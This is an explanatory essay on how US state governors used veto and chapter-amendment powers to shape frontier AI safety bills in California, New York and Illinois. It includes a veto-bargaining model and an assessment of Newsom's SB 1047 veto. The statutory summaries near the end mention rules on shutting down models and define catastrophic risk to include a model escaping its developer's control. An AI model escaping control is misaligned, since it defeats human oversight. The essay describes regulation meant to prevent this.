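# Governors as veto players on frontier AI safety bills

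## What can a governor do to a bill the legislature has passed?

An American state governor can veto a bill that the legislature has passed, and the bill then dies unless a larger majority of legislators votes to override the veto. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in three states sent their governors bills on the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence. Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the first and signed another a year later. Kathy Hochul of New York signed hers after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and JB Pritzker of Illinois signed his. All three governors are Democrats, and Democrats controlled all three legislatures, so none of them faced a legislature controlled by the other party, which is the most familiar cause of vetoes.

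A frontier AI safety bill aims to prevent disasters by putting duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. It typically requires them to publish a plan for managing the worst risks and to report serious failures to the state. State legislators have also written many bills on algorithmic discrimination, but those apply to any organisation that uses AI tools, as MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, explained in June 2025.

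Frontier developers are the companies that train frontier models. Legislators define a frontier model mainly by the computing power or money used to train it, which a developer can tally before it knows what the finished model can do. New York's RAISE Act, in the version Hochul first signed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). Illinois adds a test of company size by placing most of its duties on "large frontier developers", which Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes as those with annual gross revenues above $500 million.

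| Bill | Passed | Governor's action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | August 2024 | Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | No law |
| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 | First state law on frontier models |
| RAISE Act (New York) | June 2025 | Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, with changes agreed; she signed the changes on 27 March 2026 | Law close to SB 53, in effect from 1 January 2027 |
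| SB 315 (Illinois) | May 2026 | Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 | Law in effect from 1 January 2027; audit duties from 2028 |

The three laws are much alike, except that Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), arguing that developers will deploy the same systems in those states and everywhere else. If that is right, a governor who changes one state's bill can change the rules for companies across the country.

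### Veto and override

California's governor cannot edit a bill and has little time to decide on it. The state constitution, reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, ordinarily gives the governor twelve days to return a bill with objections, and a bill that the governor neither signs nor returns becomes law. Most of the contested bills arrive at the end of the session, when the limits are longer. The governor then has 30 days from the start of the legislature's recess in odd-numbered years, and until 30 September in even-numbered years. On that day in 2026, Newsom was finishing work on 1,160 bills, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026). He had vetoed SB 1047 one day before the same deadline in 2024, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* reported.

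Governor Newsom could not have struck out the parts of SB 1047 he disliked and signed the rest. The California constitution lets a governor who signs a bill reduce or remove only its spending items.

Legislators can override a veto and make the bill law by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The threshold is two thirds of all members, not just those voting, so an override needs 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), the official list of bills awaiting reconsideration, includes "Vote required: 27" under a bill's title. NBC Bay Area's *Is the Governor's Veto Power Too Strong* pointed out that a vote of 53 to 0 in the Assembly and 26 to 0 in the Senate would fail. Legislators have 60 calendar days to act, excluding joint recesses, according to California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions About Governor's Actions on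 Bills*. They may also let the veto stand without voting.

In practice, California legislators let the governor's veto stand. *Data on California Veto Overrides* (Micheli, 2024) dates their last override of the veto of a whole bill to July 1979, and their last override of any kind, on a single item of spending, to February 1980. The 1979 bill, AB 580, restricted the sale of insurance by bank holding companies. By 2021, governors of both parties had issued a further 8,710 vetoes, and legislators had overridden none of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The governor's all-powerful veto* (2021).

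About 90 per cent of the bills that Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed with more than two thirds of legislators in favour, CalMatters (2024) found, so the same members could have overridden him by voting the same way again. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, put their reluctance to do so down to party loyalty and self-protection. A legislator who humiliates a governor of the same party still needs that governor's signature on other bills. Instead, legislators try again. La (2026) reports in *Newsom shot down these proposals. They're back on his desk* that in the summer of 2026 they sent Newsom new versions of proposals he had already rejected, on immigrant students, data centers and public employees' pay.

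New York's rule is nearly the same on paper. Two thirds of the members elected to each chamber, or 100 of 150 Assembly members and 42 of 63 senators, can override a veto (New York State Senate, *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*). In January 2026, just after Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Democrats held 39 Senate seats with two vacant, according to Ballotpedia's *New York Legislature*, so they would have needed Republican votes to override a veto. Democrats had earlier held veto-proof majorities for three sessions running without overriding a veto, according to *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024). Richard Gottfried, who sat in the Assembly for 52 years, called an override "the nuclear option" and told Bragg and Mellins that governors have "bigger bombs than we in the legislature do".

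In New York, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill while the legislature is in session. If the governor does neither, the bill becomes law. After the legislature's final adjournment, a bill becomes law only if the governor approves it within 30 days. The ten days start only when the bill reaches the governor, which may be half a year after it passed.

### How New York rewrites a bill after passage

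That delay gives the governor and legislators time to negotiate again. They can agree on a change before she signs the bill, then enact it afterwards as a second law, called a chapter amendment. Governors once used chapter amendments to fix drafting errors. Andrew Cuomo, Hochul's predecessor, made them a way to extract concessions, and Hochul has used them more than he did, on roughly one bill in seven by Bragg and Mellins' count. The RAISE Act went through every stage of this process.

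Both chambers of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The state's constitution sets no deadline for sending a passed bill to the governor. According to MultiState, the process depends on which chamber passes the bill first. If the Assembly does, the bill must go to the governor within a set number of days. If the Senate does, as with the RAISE Act, the sponsor can ask for a hold, which by long custom lasts until the governor requests the bill. Hochul has used this custom heavily. In 2023 she let a ban on non-compete agreements wait from June until 22 December, then requested and vetoed it.

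Waiting until December suits a governor because the legislature has gone home and the public is thinking about the holidays. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, then a Manhattan senator, said that most of his colleagues assume a bill is dead if there is no deal on it by Christmas. Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group suggested to Bragg and Mellins that legislators could pass a bill in January or February and send it to the governor immediately. The governor's ten days to act would then run out while legislators were still in session and able to override a veto.

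The governor then proposes her changes in a redline, a marked-up version of the bill. Hochul sent hers in December 2025. People who had seen it told Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*) that she had replaced the original RAISE Act with text almost identical to California's SB 53. According to the article, the ten-day clock started that day, so the sponsors had less than two weeks to accept her changes, negotiate or face a veto.

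The governor, the Assembly speaker, the Senate majority leader, the bill's sponsors and their staffs bargain in private. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), a guide by a group that campaigns for open government, adds that lobbyists and state agencies often supply the changes. These changes can alter a bill's main provisions. In 2023 legislators passed a bill to publish the names of people who own limited liability companies. Property lobbyists objected, and Hochul's office negotiated the public database out of the bill.

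If the two sides agree, the governor signs the original bill and attaches a memorandum describing the changes to come. The sponsors introduce a second bill with those changes when the new session opens, both chambers pass it, and the governor signs that too. In her memorandum on the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the second bill on 27 March 2026. The original text, which she had insisted on changing, was on the statute book for the 98 days between the two signings.

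No law obliged legislators to pass the second bill, and Reinvent Albany says the arrangement rests on a handshake. If they had reneged, the original RAISE Act would have remained law, and Hochul could not have withdrawn her signature. She could have vetoed their other bills or fought them over the budget, and she presumably would not have trusted a sponsor's promise again. This seems to be untested, since MultiState knew of no legislature that had reneged, and Reinvent Albany knew of no chapter amendment that anyone had stopped. The practice continued even when Democrats took the state Senate from Republicans in 2019. The new legislature passed six chapter amendments to bills from the year before, though those bills had been almost unanimous.

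California has no such second stage, and Illinois leaves less room for delay. The *Veto Procedure* section of the Illinois constitution requires the legislature to present a bill to the governor within 30 days of passage, and then gives the governor 60 days to act. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026 and sent it to Pritzker on 26 June.

### Veto players and veto bargaining

Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. California, New York and Illinois each have at least three: the two legislative chambers and the governor. The stages at which they can stop or reshape a bill are called veto points, and the governor's desk is the last. Tsebelis also argues that the order of moves matters. A veto player who can make the others a "take it or leave it" proposal has great control over the result, because that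 player can choose the outcome it likes best from those the others would accept.

Charles Cameron studied how American presidents use this power, and called the subject veto bargaining. In *Veto Bargaining*, an extract reprinted by Smith, Roberts and Vander Wielen (2008), he says he is interested in "the consequences of an institutionalized ability to say no". These include what presidents gain by threatening a veto as well as what they block by using one. A small numerical example shows how this works, adapting the basic model in Cameron and McCarty (2004), *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, to a governor and adding a penalty for using the veto.

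In this model, the strictness of a state's AI rules runs from 0 (no rule, the status quo) to 10 (the strictest rule on offer). The legislature's favourite point is 8, and the governor's, g, is 3. Each side judges an outcome only by its distance from its own favourite. A veto does the governor political damage c, measured in the same units.

If she vetoes, the state stays at 0. That is a distance of g from what she wants, and she pays c as well. If she signs a bill at x, where x is stricter than she would like, the distance is x − g. She therefore signs when x − g is no larger than g + c, or

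x ≤ 2g + c.

With g = 3 and c = 0, the strictest bill the governor will sign is 6. A legislature that knows this passes 6, the closest it can get to 8. The legislature gets the whole benefit, because 6 is as far from the governor's 3 as 0 is, so she gains nothing by signing.

The threat of her veto has still moved the law from 8 to 6. Legislators weaken a bill before passing it because they expect a veto otherwise, which is called an anticipated reaction. It leaves few traces, and Cameron and McCarty warn that nobody can work out how strong a veto power is from how often the executive uses it. In California, some of this happens in the state Senate's appropriations committee, which decides in secret to kill hundreds of bills a year, "often at the behest of the governor's administration", CalMatters reported. There may be less of it in New York, since Hoylman-Sigal recalled "very little" discussion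 with Hochul's office while the legislature was in session.

In this model, vetoes happen only when legislators misjudge the governor's preferences, because they wouldn't bother to pass a bill they knew would fail. Suppose they think the governor may be a 4, who would sign a bill at 8, when she is really a 3. They pass 8, she vetoes it, and the result is 0, although both sides would have preferred a bill at 5. Passing 8 can still be a reasonable gamble. A safe bill at 6 leaves the legislature 2 away from what it wants, while a veto leaves it 8 away, so passing 8 is the better bet whenever legislators put the chance that she is a 3 below one in four.

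Legislators learn more about a governor when she vetoes a bill. Cameron and McCarty's version of the model, which allows repeated offers, predicts that they will come back with a milder bill. It also predicts that an executive will sometimes veto a bill he prefers to no law, to look tougher and get a better offer next time. SB 1047 followed by SB 53 roughly fits this pattern.

If the governor makes the last offer, as in New York, the law ends up at 3 instead of 6, even though both sides have the same preferences as before. After the legislature passes 8, she sends back a redline at 3 and says she will veto the bill if legislators refuse. They accept because 3 is 5 away from what they want, while a veto would leave them with 0, which is 8 away.

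The threat works only if legislators believe her. In *Veto Bargaining*, Cameron calls it a puzzle that veto threats matter at all, since a threat is "just words". Here the threat is credible when she would rather veto the passed bill than sign it, which is true only if the bill is stricter than 2g + c. At c = 0 her limit is 6, so a threat against a bill at 8 is credible. If c is 2 or more, her limit is at least 8, and legislators can ignore the redline because they know she will sign the bill they passed.

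| Cost of a veto (c) | Strictest bill she will sign | Result if the legislature makes the last offer | Result if it passes 8 and she makes the last offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The political penalty for a veto therefore weakens a governor under either procedure, but in New York she gets everything she wants until the penalty reaches 2, and then she gets nothing. New York's procedure also helps keep the penalty low, because a veto in the last days of December attracts little attention and a governor who has offered a chapter amendment can blame the legislature for turning it down. Hochul did this over the Grieving Families Act, which she vetoed twice after legislators balked at her late amendments.

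In the example, a New York legislature that knew the governor's limit could protect its bill by passing it at 6 and refusing to reopen it, because she could not then credibly threaten a veto. Legislators keep passing bills she can rewrite, which suggests that they do not know her limit in June, or that they value the headline about a strong bill more than they do in the model.

The model leaves out a good deal. It represents a bill as a single number, but a governor may accept incident reports and reject liability. It treats the legislature as one person. It ignores overrides, though this matters little for California, where the last one was in 1980, or for New York in the three sessions that Bragg and Mellins describe. It also leaves out voters, although Cameron and McCarty discuss models in which both sides try to appeal to them and legislators may want the veto. Finally, it cannot explain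 why a legislature honours a chapter amendment, because in a single round the legislature would get its bill at 8 signed and then not pass the amendment. The bargain holds only because the two sides expect to negotiate over next year's bills.

The model's largest omission is that it doesn't explain where g and c come from. A governor might have a low g because she doubts the danger, or because she fears that AI companies will leave the state. Voters who want the rules raise c. Donors or national politicians who want the bill dead can push c below zero by rewarding a veto. For a governor with g = 3, moving c from 0 to −2 lowers the limit from 6 to 4. It is hard to tell from outside whether a governor's limit reflects g or c. A governor with g = 3 and c = 0 refuses every bill above 6, and so does one with g = 4 and c = −2.

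## Why did Newsom say he vetoed SB 1047, and do his reasons explain it?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, he objected in writing that it regulated only the largest AI models, took no account of what people used them for, and went further than the evidence supported. Twelve days earlier, he had publicly raised nearly the opposite concern, that the bill would discourage AI development in California.

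### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, aimed SB 1047 at very expensive models. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's large model did not count as a developer.

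The bill was about "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

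Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and be able to shut it down. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harms, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown. It then had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy.

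Under the bill, a developer also had to assess, before releasing a model, whether the model could cause a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From January 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the state's Attorney General.

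Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking these safety rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, that is up to $10 million for the first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders. Employees punished for reporting a danger could ask a court to stop the retaliation, but people injured by a model got no new right to sue.

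The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations and guidance. The governor would have appointed five of the nine, subject to Senate confirmation.

### What legislators cut before passing it

The bill Newsom vetoed was milder than the one legislators had debated for most of the year. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists amended versions dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, and the largest changes came on 19 August. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show what Wiener gave up then and one way the bill became stricter.

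| Subject | Version of 3 July | Version of 19 August |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, reviews developers' certifications | No new office; developers report to the Attorney General |
| Statement of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury penalty |
| Ban on release | Unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause critical harm | Unreasonable risk that it "will" |
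| Independent audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Public computing cluster | The state commissions consultants to create it | A consortium drafts a plan, if legislators fund it |

Wiener also removed the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened, according to KQED's *California Blinks*. But the final text still let the Attorney General seek a court order over a violation that had not yet hurt anyone, and seek penalties over an imminent threat.

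Wiener told KQED that he had made his changes on advice from safety groups, academics, start-ups and developers, including Anthropic. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, Politico, 2024) also reports that he worked on amendments with Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that opponents forced out another provision, the limited duty exception. That exception had tied the bill's duties more closely to how dangerous a model was compared with what people could already get. Gary Marcus, a scientist who wanted tougher rules, told KQED that the result was "watered down".

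Newsom seems to have asked for none of this. Wiener said that Newsom's office did not engage with his own while the bill was moving through the legislature. So Wiener was bargaining with the bill's critics without knowing what Newsom would accept.

### The votes and the two sides

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Senate total was three votes above the two-thirds threshold for an override, but the Assembly total was six below it, so the same votes would not have overridden the veto. Senate support had also slipped since an earlier version passed by 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). Legislators never voted on an override, and CalMatters' page on the bill still lists the veto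 as awaiting consideration.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. So did the investors Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and Ron Conway, the California Chamber of Commerce, several Bay Area Democrats in Congress, and the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. So did Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. More than a hundred Hollywood figures endorsed it in the week before the veto, Fortune (2024) reported. Anthropic supported the amended bill without fully endorsing it.

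Voters also favoured SB 1047, by 62 per cent to 25 per cent in a poll that the AI Policy Institute ran with Dean Ball, a policy writer critical of the bill. The institute had published earlier polls favourable to the bill, and it worked with Ball so that neither side could blame the wording. Mowshowitz, who reports the poll, concedes that most people had given the subject little thought, so the result does not show that many would have punished Newsom for a veto.

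### What Newsom said in September

The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it 20 days later. Before the veto, on 17 September, he discussed the bill on stage with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at the company's Dreamforce conference. Newsom said he was worried about "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). Open-source developers release their models for anyone to download and change. He also said that he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones and that he "can't solve for everything".

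Most of his other remarks that day were about California's lead in the industry. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He described some other AI bills awaiting his signature as "more surgical". He also doubted that many people with feelings about SB 1047 had read it, Government Technology reported. After these remarks, bettors on the site Polymarket cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 46 to 20 per cent that day, according to Mowshowitz.

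Newsom sounded less decided in an interview at the same conference. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, that he had just stood backstage listening to two AI experts argue over whether he should sign. SB 1047 was one of those rare bills, he said, where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was". He added that what mattered was how persuasive the caller was. An undecided governor might reasonably want to hear the best arguments from both sides, so the remark may not mean that he had no view of his own. Either way, it is hard to reconcile with a fixed objection to the bill's size threshold, which anyone who had read the bill's definitions could have raised months earlier.

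### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) conceded several points to the bill's supporters. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe to act. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and he wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" that the state could enforce. He also rejected the view that California had no role in regulating national security risks, and said that a California-only approach might well be warranted. This was a rebuff to OpenAI, which Fortune reported had urged him to leave the matter to the federal government.

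In his veto message, Newsom did not object to the shutdown requirement, the audits or the penalties. Mowshowitz argued that the bill would mainly have made companies that spend $100 million on a model write, publish and follow a safety protocol. He found it hard to see how someone who wanted mandatory safety protocols could object to that.

Newsom's best-known objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so.

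Newsom was right that the bill left out smaller models. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year, but it could not have lowered the $100 million minimum training cost. A dangerous model that cost $5 million to train would have stayed outside the law until legislators changed it.

This is a strange reason to veto the bill, though, because the veto left both small and large models unregulated. If Newsom wanted a 9 on the earlier 0-to-10 scale of strictness and the bill was a 7, signing it would have left him 2 points from his goal, and vetoing it 9 points. He could have signed it and asked legislators for a second bill on small models the following year.

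The objection works only if a weak law is worse than no law, perhaps because legislators would have considered the job done and moved on. That sometimes happens, but Newsom gave no evidence that it would happen here, and Wiener was unlikely to lose interest in the subject. Newsom also signed other AI bills that month despite their limited coverage. One of them, AB 2655, required online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, but it applied only to those with at least a million users in California. A year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out large models.

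Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto the bill if it had also covered small models. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quotes, asked whether anyone in California believed that Newsom's stated reason was the real one.

Newsom's handling of another bill gives reason to doubt that he vetoed SB 1047 because it was too narrow. The day before that veto, he released his veto of a bill requiring human operators in heavy self-driving trucks, and said he had offered its backers several amendments that they did not accept. He was evidently willing to ask for changes to a bill. He had months to ask Wiener to widen SB 1047, but by Wiener's account his office never did. Wiener is not a neutral witness, but he would have had little reason to hide a request from the governor for a stricter bill.

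Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed the bill, thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, which suggests she did not read his veto message as a call to regulate them.

Newsom's second objection was that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The bill would have applied the same rules to a large model that answers customers' questions as to one that helps run a power grid, and no rules to a small model that helps run the same grid.

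Many people in AI policy hold a version of this view. They argue that the law should regulate uses because safety is not a property of a model, and the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Newsom's record fits this view fairly well. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), a press release from the day of the veto, says that he had signed 17 AI bills in the previous 30 days, though it lists 18. Eleven of the 18 deal with particular uses, such as sexual deepfakes, election advertising, copies of performers' voices and decisions by health insurers. But AB 2013 doesn't fit, because it requires developers to describe the data they trained a system on, whatever people use the system for.

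This argument is weaker as a criticism of SB 1047. The bill set no standards for individual functions, as Mowshowitz pointed out. It addressed whether a model was safe enough to release at all, and a company using the model for customer service would have faced no extra rules. Use-based rules also do little about the harms that concerned Wiener, because someone who wants help building a biological weapon will not disclose that purpose. Once a developer has put a capable model online for download, the state has very little control over what people do with it, so the last practical time to check it is before release.

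Rules on uses could also cost businesses more than SB 1047 would have. Ball, who opposed the bill, warned that such rules would create heavy paperwork for ordinary companies. He cited state contractors, who already had to document every use of generative AI under an order Newsom had issued. Regulating uses was an odd direction for Newsom to take if his main worry was the burden on innovation.

Newsom's third complaint in his veto message was that SB 1047 was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how quickly AI systems are gaining abilities and what dangers follow. He wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. His example of the right approach was the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was drafting guidance on national security risks.

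Wiener's bill already relied on that institute. It required developers to consider the institute's guidance and the state's audit rules to be consistent with that guidance. It also required the yearly update of the computing threshold to reflect scientific literature and new technology. The audits, test records and incident reports would also have given the state much of the evidence that Newsom said it lacked.

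Asking for demonstrated risks is also a problem because nobody can demonstrate an unprecedented kind of catastrophe before it happens, and Newsom had just agreed that California should not wait for one. The sort of forecast he wanted could help, but it would not demonstrate the risk.

Even so, this is the most believable of the three objections. Newsom had already drawn this line between demonstrable and hypothetical risks at Dreamforce, so he did not invent it for the veto message. He also acted on it the day he vetoed the bill by signing SB 896, which required the state's emergency services office to assess threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including ones that could cause mass casualties. He told the office to study water systems within a year and communications after that.

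### The case that Newsom was sincere

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that three academics would help the state work out rules for AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They were to study the capabilities and risks of frontier models. The bill's supporters were unimpressed, because Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had her own AI start-up. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, told White and Korte that the choice made her sceptical that anything meaningful would come of it. Li replied that it would be odd to write safeguards without involving the people building AI, and that big technology companies had long had the most say.

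Olle's suspicion was reasonable in September 2024, since appointing a panel is a well-known way to avoid acting on an issue. But the panel did produce a report, which the Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced the following June. Newsom had also promised to work with legislators on a new bill in the next session, and he later signed one. This supports Ball's limited claim at the time that Newsom meant it when he said he wanted to regulate AI. Jack Clark of Anthropic also believed Newsom, and welcomed his agreement that developers should have safety policies. Mowshowitz thought Clark was being diplomatic, which is likely, since Anthropic would need to work with Newsom on the next bill.

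There is also plenty of evidence that Newsom's fear of over-regulation was sincere. He had vetoed an earlier version of the self-driving truck bill in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, he went into politics partly out of irritation at a city rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation and often fights him over technology, complained that "his favorite word is 'innovation'". He did not simply do what the industry wanted, either. In 2024 he signed a bill against addictive social media feeds for children over the objections of trade groups, one of which had Meta and Google as members.

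But this explanation makes Newsom sincere about a different reason from the one he stressed in his veto message. A governor who worries about over-regulation has reason to reject SB 1047 for being too strict, but not for leaving small models out.

Mowshowitz goes further and says that Newsom contradicted himself by first worrying about the bill's effect on small developers and then faulting it for exempting them. I would not go that far, because "chilling" could also refer to the bill's indirect effects. Many start-ups build on models that large developers give away. SB 1047 required large developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor modified copies of them would cause critical harms, and a company such as Meta might have decided to stop releasing models. That would have hurt the start-ups even though the bill did not cover them.

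It is unclear whether that would have happened. Mowshowitz found no notable movement in the share prices of the large AI companies on 17 September, when the bill's chances dropped, or on the first trading day after the veto. He concluded that investors did not expect the bill to do much damage. This is only weak evidence, because the cost of a safety protocol would barely affect the value of a company like Nvidia, and most start-ups have no share price.

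Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED that few people in Sacramento could predict what the bill would do to the industry and many industry voices were calling it dangerous, so a veto may have looked like the safer step. This explanation doesn't require Newsom to have had deep conviction or acted in bad faith, and it fits what he said in September better than the veto message does. It also makes sense of the remark about the last caller, since a governor who can't judge a technical dispute himself has to decide whom to trust.

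If Kousser is right, Newsom still had a reason to make the veto sound better. Most voters favoured the bill, and it is easier to tell them that it was too weak than that it was too strict. Ball suspected him of trying to hide the veto by announcing it on a Sunday, during a San Francisco 49ers football game. That seems less likely, because the governor's office published a long press release about it the same day.

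Newsom's demand for better evidence and his preference for regulating uses of AI can explain why he signed narrower AI bills, appointed the panel and remained open to another frontier bill. His complaint about small models explains almost nothing he did. His worry about innovation explains the veto itself much better, but he gave it only a few phrases in his veto message, and nothing he said that month shows how much of it was his own judgement and how much came from the people calling him.

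## Why did Newsom sign SB 53 a year later?

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report some serious incidents to the state. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law leaves out most of what made SB 1047 strict, but it still singles out developers of very large models, a focus he had cited as a reason for the veto.

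### From the veto to a new bill

The three academics Newsom appointed on the day of the veto led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025), which summed up its approach as "trust but verify". They released a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued the final report on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

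The governor's experts mostly recommended disclosure. Developers would publish the risks they had found, their precautions and the results of their tests before release. They would have to report accidents, and users could report them voluntarily. The experts also favoured broader whistleblower protection. The bill's sponsors, quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), conceded that the report endorsed no particular bill. But the report gave Wiener a list of measures the governor's own experts supported.

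Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January and said early in the year that he was "closely monitoring" the group's work (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). The Senate passed an early version, focused on whistleblowers, by 37 votes to 0 in May. On 8 July, three weeks after the report came out, Wiener amended the bill to add published safety protocols and incident reports.

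The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then made the bill stricter. At a hearing on 16 July, it added a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats and yearly third-party audits, which would start in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. To spare start-ups, it also limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. The committee's staff analysis for that hearing, *SB 53* (2025), presents the audits as one of the Working Group's ideas. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told Bloomberg Law in *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that companies would define their own protocols, publish them and then have to follow them. The auditors would have checked whether companies followed their protocols.

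Legislators amended the bill on 2 September, after the Assembly's appropriations committee released it, and again on the Assembly floor on 5 September. By then they had removed the audits and changed so much else that Bauer-Kahan's committee held another hearing on 11 September. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill reached Newsom on 23 September. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reported that he had hinted at his support in a conversation with Bill Clinton the week before he signed.

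### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet that investigated the bill's drafting, counted five of these when Newsom signed the bill: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

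A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about such a model, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The state sets no standard for these frameworks, so a company that writes a weak one and follows it complies with the law. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days.

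"Catastrophic risk" means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. Before releasing a model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of these risks. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries about models it uses internally, normally every three months.

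| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 after the July hearing | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Developer must disclose whether it can | No specific rule |
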